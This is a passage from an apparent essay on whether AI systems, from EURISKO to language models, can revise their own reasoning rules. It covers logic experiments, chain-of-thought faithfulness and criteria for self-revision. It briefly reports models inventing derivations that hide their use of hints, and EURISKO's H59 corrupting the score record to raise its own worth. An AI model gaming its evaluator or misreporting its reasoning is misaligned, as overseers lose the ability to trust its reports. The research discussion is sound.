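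GPT-4o and o3-mini got at least 98% right with every group of operators on chains of six to ten steps. Llama 3.1 70B got about 66% right with unfamiliar operators on chains of eight and nine steps, compared with 94% with standard ones. It still got at least 92% right with ZENT, an unfamiliar name for a familiar rule, so its errors came from the unfamiliar rules and not their names.

Some of the errors looked like a return to the ordinary rule for "and". On two-step chains with DREM, which is true when A and B have the same value, all 14 of Claude Sonnet 4's wrong answers were what "and" would have given. But a chain of "and"s is usually false, so many of these errors could be explained by a general tendency to answer "False", which the model showed on longer chains.

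GPT-4o also handled new rules differently from old ones. The prompt asked for only "True" or "False", and the model gave a correct one-word answer to every problem with "and" or "or", even those with five steps. On two-step problems with TARN, its answers were almost as short, but only 36% were right, worse than guessing. In a separate sample, asking it to show its work raised its score from 33% to 100%. GPT-4o could use "and" in one step but had to work out TARN from its definition, like Nava's chess learner with the knight's move. Unlike the learner, it would not progress by repeating the exercise in new conversations, because its weights don't change.

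An old rule causes more trouble when the new one uses the same symbol. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the formal rules of a small programming language and asked them to predict the results of programs. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". Another replaced the usual symbols with letters from an ancient alphabet. Most models could match the formal rules to descriptions of them almost perfectly, even when the meanings had changed, but using the rules was harder. The table shows the percentage of 162 fairly short programs whose results the models predicted correctly.

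| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason in steps | 77 | 48 | 2 |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

DS-Qwen 32B could usually handle unfamiliar symbols but almost never a "+" that meant subtraction. This suggests that it had more trouble setting aside the old meaning than learning a new one. QwQ 32B's score with swapped meanings rose from 7% to 71% when Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in a different formal notation.

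Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the new rules nearly perfectly on these programs, so language models can override a familiar meaning. But on computer-generated programs, typically about 800 lines long, it scored 69% with the usual meanings and 26% or 39% with exchanged ones, depending on the notation. Length made the task harder even with the usual meanings, and exchanging them lowered the score further. A model told to use LP could similarly apply the logic correctly in a short example but not throughout a long argument. Newer models may follow new rules for longer than these did.

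### Taking back a conclusion

In everyday reasoning, a new premise often cancels a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety can fly, and will drop that assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this defeasible reasoning and have developed formal versions of it since the 1970s.

Researchers have built several tests of whether language models can reason in this way. *DERELAB* (2026) points out that many earlier tests did not introduce new information in stages. It also tests for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *ArgGYM* (2026), another benchmark, uses a program to verify its problems.

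A model could score perfectly on such tests without changing its logic. It might use the rule "birds fly unless there is reason to think otherwise" throughout, and withdraw its conclusion that Tweety flies only because it has learned something new. To test whether an instruction changes the rule itself, researchers could give a model the same facts under two instructions, so that any difference in its answers must come from the instruction. A model told that "birds fly" is a rule of thumb should withdraw its conclusion when it learns that Tweety is a penguin, while a model told that the rule has no exceptions should keep it. Researchers could also add that Tweety is yellow, which should make no difference under either instruction, to detect a model that withdraws its conclusion whenever it learns something new.

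### Changing probabilities

Another test for a fixed rule is whether a model's probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the updates made by models from five families with those expected under Bayes' rule. The two correlated more strongly in larger and more capable models.

This seems to conflict with *BayesBench*, in which larger models often became far too certain about coins, but a correlation can be high even when every update is too large or too small by the same proportion. The square-root rule, for example, halves every change in the logarithm of the odds, so on that scale its updates would correlate perfectly with the Bayesian ones.

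*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a stricter test, based on how a model's probabilities shift as it adds its own answers to the text. A Bayesian reasoner can't expect its own predictions to push its probabilities in a particular direction. Suppose it gives heads a 60% chance, and would raise this to 64% after heads and lower it to 54% after tails. The average is 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 54% = 60%, the same as the starting probability. If both results raised the probability, the model would become more confident in heads without evidence.

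A model may also be consistent within one conversation but not between conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a test in which a model gives probabilities for related future events, first in separate chats and then together in one. To be consistent, it can't, for instance, rate an event as more likely to happen by June than by December. In a single chat, the model can use its earlier answers to make the later ones fit, so consistency there is weaker evidence of a stable set of beliefs than consistency across separate chats.

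None of these tests requires a model to adopt a different rule. A simple experiment would be to explain the square-root rule to a model, show it a few coin flips, and check which rule its updated probabilities fit. Longer runs of flips would show whether the model gradually went back to Bayes' rule.

### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

A model can write "I am now reasoning by LP" because that is a likely reply to the instruction. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models could define concepts almost perfectly but struggled to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to use it.

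Detailed written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reasoned than a bare statement, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt. Models often used the hint without mentioning it and invented derivations to support the answer. In other studies, models made a mistake in their written reasoning but corrected it without saying so before answering. A model could also reach a conclusion by classical logic and then write an LP argument for it.

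A model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. On seven-step problems, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in 450 attempts. Rao and colleagues found that in all 31, the model worked through every step correctly and reached "True", then answered "False". When they showed it the same reasoning in a new conversation, it gave the right answer every time. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed all 31 errors.

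Written reasoning deserves more trust when a model can't solve the problem without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that support this, along with a later one in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. In one comparison described in *Lie to Me* (2026), models trained to reason at length described their actual reasoning considerably more faithfully than other models did, though the comparison tested only one kind of hint. GPT-4o's results with TARN fit this pattern, since it needed to write out the steps to get the answers right. A long LP argument would probably require written steps too, so the steps would be worth reading, but the conclusions would still need separate checks.

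*Position* (2026) describes testing a model's explanation by changing the factor it gave as decisive. Suppose a model told to use LP does not conclude Q and gives the reason that P might be both true and false. Researchers could then specify that P is simply false. Q now follows from "P or Q" even in LP, so the model should accept it. If it still does not, the stated reason was not what decided its answer, or was only part of it.

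### One conversation or a lasting change

A model that passes all of these tests and uses LP correctly throughout a long conversation will still go back to its old answers in a new conversation without the instruction, because only the text it was given had changed. A saved instruction that software adds to every prompt, like those the hyperagents rewrote, would make the change last longer, but anyone could undo it by deleting a few lines.

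A change to the model's own rules would last after the instruction was removed. It should also carry over to new subjects and to tasks in which nobody mentions logic, such as checking a contract for contradictions. The model should eventually apply the new rules without a reminder or a worked-out definition, just as GPT-4o uses "and" without either.

Changes to a model's weights can meet these conditions. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes an attempt to edit particular patterns of logical reasoning inside a model while leaving the others intact. In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large set of rule-following tasks and found that they also followed rules better in new tasks. In both cases the researchers made the change, and Hu and colleagues improved the models' general ability to follow rules, not their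 use of any particular logic.

While the instructions were in the prompt, they changed which conclusions the models drew, but they could not change the models' weights. The researchers proposed the new rules and judged the answers, and the models had no control over whether the rules stayed in effect after the conversation ended.

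## What would count as a system revising its own reasoning rules

A model that follows LP until the conversation ends has changed its answers, but few people would say that it has revised its logic. Some would also deny that any program in the earlier cases revised its logic, even the ones that rewrote their own code. Whatever a program changes about itself, something underneath keeps running as before, so one can always claim that only the data changed.

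In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described how a program can count as changing itself at one level of description but not at another. Some Lisp programs can alter their own structure, so they change themselves when described in Lisp. But a computer may run Lisp through an interpreter, a program that reads each instruction and carries it out. The Lisp program is data for the interpreter, so at this level the only program running is the interpreter, which doesn't change. Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes* reprints the main passages.

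### Five lines that replace a rule

The following program predicts the tosses of a coin:

```
rule = "same side as last time"
for each toss after the first:
    prediction = carry out the rule
    if the prediction is wrong:
        rule = "opposite side from last time"
```

Suppose the coin alternates, starting with heads. The program predicts heads for the second toss, gets tails, and replaces its rule. From then on all its predictions are right. It seems to have rejected a bad rule and adopted a better one.

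Yet the five lines don't change while the program runs, only the text stored under the name "rule". One unchanging rule also covers everything the program does: predict the same side as last time until a prediction fails, and the opposite side after that. Anyone can likewise describe EURISKO or a hyperagent as a fixed Lisp or Python interpreter working on changing data.

This argument applies too widely. Turing pointed out that a single digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, given the right program. An engineer could replace a classical theorem prover with one that uses LP, or with a chess program, without changing the computer. If that meant nothing fundamental had changed, no two programs would differ fundamentally.

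Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour applies to people too. A doctor who learns statistics and stops trusting small trials has changed her rules of conduct, though her neurons obey the same laws of behaviour as before. Hofstadter likewise holds that people change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules, but can't think their neurons "into running some nonneural way".

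Anyone who denies on these grounds that a program can revise its reasoning must say the same of the doctor, or find a relevant difference. A Python interpreter's rules cover matters such as how to look up a variable. Like the laws of physics, they don't determine whether a conclusion follows from its premises. So the fact that people wrote the interpreter, while nobody wrote the laws of physics, doesn't seem to be a relevant difference.

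Hofstadter also explains why a program needs some fixed layer to run. Carroll's Tortoise demanded a further premise before he would accept any step of an argument, and a machine that needed permission to apply each rule would likewise never reach a conclusion. Real machines avoid this because their lowest-level rules are built into the hardware and "run without permission".

### A fixed procedure with a changing logic

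In 1975 Robert Jeroslow introduced "experimental logics", in which a fixed procedure can change its axioms and even what it accepts as a proof. The philosopher Martin Kaså, in an abstract on PhilArchive, calls them rather crude representations of theories that develop step by step. *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* notes in its abstract that people who revise a theory sometimes delete or add axioms, and may even revise how they reason.

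Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, gives the definitions. An experimental logic is a computable relation H(t, x, y), which means that at time t the system accepts y as a justification of the statement x. A statement x is stable if the system eventually settles on one justification for it:

for some t and y, H(s, x, y) holds at every time s from t onwards.

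The logic is convergent if every statement that it accepts again and again, without end, is stable.

For example, a hospital computer might start by accepting any classical derivation from its records. When it finds that the records contradict each other about a patient's allergy, it begins to accept only derivations valid in LP. Before the change, it could derive "The patient has a broken leg" from the contradiction alone, but afterwards it may have no justification for that statement. The computer has changed a rule of inference, although a fixed program determined when to change it and what to change it to.

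An experimental logic may reverse its answer about each statement any finite number of times, so the statements it finally keeps can go beyond what any fixed formal system proves. A theorem prover reverses its answer about a statement at most once, from "no proof yet" to "proved". Godziszewski describes a procedure that can reverse its answer once in the other direction. It first answers that a formal system is consistent, then generates the system's theorems and switches to "inconsistent" if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the procedure's first answer is right and never changes, though Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

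Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Trial and Error Mathematics*, study a similar kind of system that Magari devised in the 1970s. It has a fixed list of every statement in its language, and works as follows:

1. Add the next statement on the list to the axioms, and keep deriving consequences.
2. If a contradiction appears, find the shortest opening stretch of the current axioms that leads to it.
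3. Drop the last axiom in that stretch, and continue from the next statement on the list.

Suppose the system also has the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which are consistent, and never drops them. Each statement on the list is eventually either kept or dropped permanently. If a statement P is dropped permanently, it contradicts earlier statements that were kept, so those statements prove not-P. The final collection therefore proves or disproves every statement of arithmetic. Gödel showed that no consistent formal system containing arithmetic can do that, so the collection cannot be the set of theorems of any such system.

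But nobody can tell in general when an answer has become final. Suppose the list begins with Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the system will eventually calculate a counterexample and drop it. If it is true, the system will keep it forever, even if Peano arithmetic can't prove it. Either way, the final answer is right. If the list begins with the denial of the conjecture instead, and the conjecture is true but unprovable, the denial never leads to a contradiction, so the system keeps it forever even though it is false.

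Jeroslow proved that a consistent, convergent experimental logic that includes Peano arithmetic and obeys the ordinary laws of logic always fails to accept some true statement of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. If the logic also settles every question, it must accept the denial of that statement, so it goes beyond every formal system partly by accepting something false.

Magari's systems change their axioms but not their method of deduction. Amidei and colleagues also study a version that replaces a faulty axiom instead of discarding it, using a fixed function to choose the replacement. They construct a complete extension of Peano arithmetic that this version can reach and Magari's original can't. The way a system responds to a contradiction can therefore affect which theory it reaches, even if its logic never changes.

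These systems show that a fixed procedure doesn't require a fixed logic. But the objection is right that every system has a fixed layer, so anyone claiming self-revision has to specify which layer changed. It also matters how much of the new rule was already in the layer below. In the five-line program, the programmer had written both rules and the condition for switching between them. A Python interpreter contains nothing about how to review a paper, so when a hyperagent rewrites its reviewing instructions, the new standard must come from somewhere other than the interpreter.

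### When the old rules approve the new ones

A system that can change its reasoning rules may still be unable to base that change on reasons. If it uses its existing rules to justify the change, the rules it uses seem to be its deepest ones, and they remain unchanged. If it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happens to the system, like an injury.

Constitutions raise the same problem, and Turing compared a machine's changeable rules to the United States Constitution. Its amendment clause requires three quarters of the states to ratify a change. Suppose they used that clause to raise the requirement to four fifths. The old and new clauses would apply at different times, which is the natural reply to the objection that the new clause cannot draw authority from a clause it contradicts. Similarly, in Turing's example, the notice from Tommy's mother told him to destroy it once he had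 the shoes, and he could do so without contradiction.

This reply leaves one rule in place throughout: follow the current amendment clause, and then whatever clause it lawfully puts in its place. But that rule excludes very little. A series of lawful amendments could end by giving the power of amendment to a king or a lottery. Survival at the deepest level is therefore compatible with changing nearly everything that people care about. (Hofstadter, in *Metamagical Themas*, devotes a chapter to Nomic, a self-modifying game based on this feature of law.)

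Rules for forming beliefs can also recommend their own replacement. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), noted that people need a method to estimate anything, including the accuracy of methods. He calls a method immodest if it estimates that it is at least as accurate as any rival. A modest method is like a consumer magazine that rates a competing magazine as a best buy and itself as unacceptable, so that a reader who trusted it would stop using it.

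Lewis worked this out for a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. For a coin, each method estimates the chance of heads by adding λ imaginary tosses, half of them heads, to the real ones:

(heads so far + λ/2) / (tosses so far + λ).

With λ = 2, this is the reference calculation in *BayesBench*. A larger λ makes the method more cautious. Lewis measured accuracy by squared error and derived which value each method would recommend:

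recommended λ = (1 − S) / (S − 1/2),

where S is the expected value, according to the method itself, of (share of heads)² + (share of tails)² over the whole series of tosses.

Suppose a series will have 100 tosses, and eight of the first ten are heads. The method with λ = 2 gives S ≈ 0.657 and recommends λ ≈ 2.19. That method recommends 2.27, and repeating the step leads to about 2.32, which recommends itself. The estimated chance of heads on the next toss falls from 75.0% to 74.3%. The change is small, but the reasoner has stopped using λ = 2 on that method's own recommendation. It still uses the same measure of accuracy and the same list of rival methods.

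Whether a method supports its own use also depends on the evidence. It can support its own use now and a rival's after ten more tosses, so a system with no reason to change methods today may have one later.

However, the fact that a method recommends itself is a poor reason to trust it. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball. A more serious example comes from his own mathematics. After a single toss that lands heads, the only method in Carnap's family that recommends itself is λ = 0, which assigns probability 1 to heads on the next toss. Lewis thought this clearly unreasonable and concluded that something was wrong with his assumptions, such as the measure of accuracy or the choice of rivals. He still regarded immodesty as necessary for stable trust, and repeated in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*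 that anyone who trusts a modest method should start by replacing it, as the method itself recommends.

A system can also choose between methods by their results. *In Search for Optimal Methods* describes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's "meta-induction", whose simplest form copies whichever available method has predicted best so far. If a coin alternated between heads and tails, it would soon copy a method that predicts alternation. It would even copy a clairvoyant who kept being right. The rule for copying never changes, but it allows large changes in how the system predicts.

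Another weakness of the dilemma is that even if some part of a system must survive each change to approve it, it doesn't follow that any part must survive all the changes. Suppose a system judges theories by their accuracy, consistency and simplicity. It could use the first two standards to replace its standard of simplicity. It could then use consistency and the new standard of simplicity to replace its standard of accuracy, and finally use the two new standards to replace its standard of consistency. Each step leaves two standards unchanged, but after the third step none of the original standards is left.

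If Boghossian and Wright are right, such revision has a limit, because any reasoner that applies rules must keep some form of the step from a general rule to a case. The Red Queen machine also keeps a fixed standard in practice, because it judges every new reviewer by the same labelled examples. But the argument does not require all reasoned change to rest on one permanent rule.

A change can be reasoned even if nothing approved it in advance. Under Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, a system has a reason to keep a change only after making it, when rewards start to come in faster.

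### Five criteria

A useful definition of self-revision must exclude the five-line program without requiring a system to rebuild itself from nothing. Five criteria help define self-revision, and a system can meet some of them without meeting the others.

A change of reasoning rules should alter which conclusions the system accepts from the same evidence, so rewriting code is not enough. Jiang Zhang and colleagues cite a classification by Roman Yampolskiy whose lowest level is self-modification that needn't improve anything. Their example is the polymorphic virus, a malicious program that keeps altering its own code while doing the same thing. EURISKO's R26′ also fails this test, because it defined the same concepts as R26 and only ran under different conditions. The hyperagent that began to reject borderline papers passes, because it could give a different verdict on the same paper.

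This criterion is harder to apply when a system has limited time, because a better heuristic may lead it to a conclusion it would not have reached before, even though it would always have accepted the argument if shown it. Researchers should therefore show the old and new versions the same finished argument and ask whether the conclusion follows. If both accept the argument but only the new version finds it on its own, the change is in the heuristics.

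The system should also start the change itself. A language model that switches to LP at a user's request fails this test. The hyperagents that created a memory file without instructions to do so come much closer to passing. One might object that people wrote the hyperagents' first program and told them to modify their code. Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing replied that nobody can be certain his own original work didn't grow from a seed a teacher had planted.

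According to Hofstadter, Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, held that no computer wants anything, because someone else programmed it. Hofstadter answers that people didn't program themselves from nothing either, and they still have desires. A fairer requirement than programming oneself from nothing is that the content of the new rule should not come ready-made from outside. The five-line program fails because its programmer wrote the second rule in advance. The hyperagents had a standing order to make changes, but no one told them which changes to make. They pass only in part, because their language models drew heavily on training data, as when they reproduced a known formula for choosing parents.

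A change should count as a revision, rather than drift, only if it happens because the system found fault with the old rule. EURISKO meets this condition in the case of H12, where it made a bad change from "and" to "or" and then wrote a heuristic against such changes. R1-Zero does not meet it, because its training program made successful answers more likely without R1-Zero itself ever identifying anything wrong with its way of reasoning.

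Detecting a problem is easier than finding its cause. When a list of axioms leads to a contradiction, Magari's systems always reject the last axiom in the shortest stretch that produces it. If "all swans are white" comes before "this swan is black", the system discards the observation and keeps the generalisation. The fault is real, but the rule ignores which statement is better supported. Language models have also had difficulty here. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models without outside feedback often failed to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes did worse after revising it. Those models are now old, but the finding is a reason to test a system's diagnosis. Researchers could remove the evidence of the fault from the system's records, run it again, and see whether it makes the same change.

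A revision should last, and it should generalise beyond the problem that prompted it. DiscoRL's learning rule meets both conditions, since new agents could use it in games that weren't used to discover it. An instruction to use LP doesn't qualify because its effect ends with the conversation. Cao and Yang note that a model may likewise invent a useful concept while working on a problem but lose it when the context disappears. They want systems to store such concepts and later build the successful ones into the model, while keeping the store open to correction. Revisions to reasoning rules should also stay open to correction, because a system that could never drop a bad rule would have lost some of its ability to revise itself.

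The last criterion is whether the change reaches the evaluator. Hyperagents don't meet it because the researchers kept the tasks and scoring fixed. The Red Queen machine partly meets it because it replaces its reviewers. Iacob and colleagues argue that this lets the search pursue aims that a fixed objective can't express, such as a sequence of changing goals. Reaching the evaluator makes a change deeper, but not necessarily better. H59 raised its own Worth by corrupting the record that EURISKO's scores depended on. AIDE²'s final agent repaired a faulty scoring script, but the same access would have let it do harm.

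The first two criteria are the minimum for self-revision, because if either is missing, the framework stays the same or something other than the system changes it. The third separates a reasoned revision from a lucky one. Persistence and access to the evaluator can be partial. Requiring full control of the evaluator would be too strict, since people also rely on experiments and other people's judgment to correct them.

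### Cao and Yang's ladder

Cao and Yang rank systems by a related standard in their paper of July 2026. Their ladder takes account of how a system searches, whether it can invent and reuse concepts, and whether it controls the standard of success. It has four levels:

- **L0:** The system answers within a framework that people supply, with no loop for improving its answers. Ordinary chatbots are at this level.
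- **L1:** The system proposes answers, tests them with a fixed evaluator and tries again. An example is FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator selects those that produce good mathematical constructions.
- **L2:** The system can also extend its own vocabulary, but people still supply the field of work and the evaluator. DreamCoder, for instance, solves programming tasks, turns fragments that keep recurring into new functions, and uses these in later tasks.
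- **L3:** The system decides which gaps in its understanding matter, invents concepts to fill them, keeps and reuses those concepts, and revises its standards as it goes.

They claim that no current general AI system clearly reaches L3, which is more careful than their statement that "the top rung is empty". They call the Red Queen machine a partial exception to the rule that evaluators stay fixed, and describe EURISKO as an early attempt to go beyond a fixed evaluator.

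They also give a test for whether a new concept is worth having. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to a task f that a system can find within a set amount of searching, or infinity if it finds none. Let L′(f) be the same length once the system has the new concept. The concept has to repay the cost of defining it:

length of its definition + sum of L′(f) < sum of L(f).

A new concept also has to make some tasks solvable for the first time. Suppose ten tasks each take 40 symbols, and a new concept defined in 20 symbols cuts each solution to 25. The total, including the definition, falls from 400 to 270, so the concept meets the first condition. But the two conditions don't work well together. If even one task was previously unsolvable, the total without the concept is infinite, so any concept that makes all the tasks solvable meets the first condition, however long its definition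 is. It would be better to count the savings only on tasks that the system could solve both with and without the concept.

Cao and Yang illustrate L3 with a model that has never learned any mathematics and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. The test is whether it would invent the concept of number and use it again later. They say no current system does this, but they report no experiment. AM arguably did something like it when it got from equal sets to the concept of number, though Lenat and Brown later attributed much of AM's success to Lisp.

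For this reason Cao and Yang call for an "operational, ablation-based criterion". In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure what it can no longer do. The comparison between hyperagents and a version with a fixed proposer was an ablation of this kind. For EURISKO, the most informative ablation would be a run without Lenat's morning reviews.

Ablation can show that a new component matters, but not what kind of component it is. To test for a new rule of inference, researchers could restore the old rule, leave the system's beliefs and heuristics alone, and see whether the old conclusions come back. This would be fairly easy with a program that stores its rules separately, and much harder with a neural network, where a rule may depend on weights that also do other things.

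Moving up the ladder is also different from changing logic. A system could invent a new vocabulary and still reason classically, and the hospital computer could switch from classical logic to LP without inventing anything. A single system at L3 might also have to do more than any one person does. Cao and Yang say that human science partly overcomes the problem of judging new ideas by having many researchers pursue different interests, with the community learning only later which ideas were valuable. They also warn that a system able to revise its own standards could drift from its original goals, and that its designers would need to build in human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start.

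### The cases compared

The table applies the five criteria to the main cases. An asterisk marks a judgment based directly on a statement by the system's designers, Kripke, or Cao and Yang. The other judgments are inferences from how each system works. "Could" means the design allows it but nobody has shown a working example, and a dash means there was no change of reasoning to assess.

| Case | Alters accepted conclusions | System starts it | Finds fault with old rule | Lasts and generalises | Reaches the evaluator |
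|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry, told a rule he lacks | No* | – | – | – | – |
| EURISKO | Mostly no | Partly | Sometimes* | Partly | Partly* |
| Gödel machine | Could* | Could* | Not required | Could | Could* |
| Experimental logic | Could | Partly | Could | Could | No |
| Hyperagents | Sometimes | Partly | Sometimes | Partly | No* |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly* |
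| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No |
| SEAL | Mostly no | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| DiscoRL's agents | Yes | No | No | Yes* | No |
| Language model told to use new rules | Yes | No | No | No | No |
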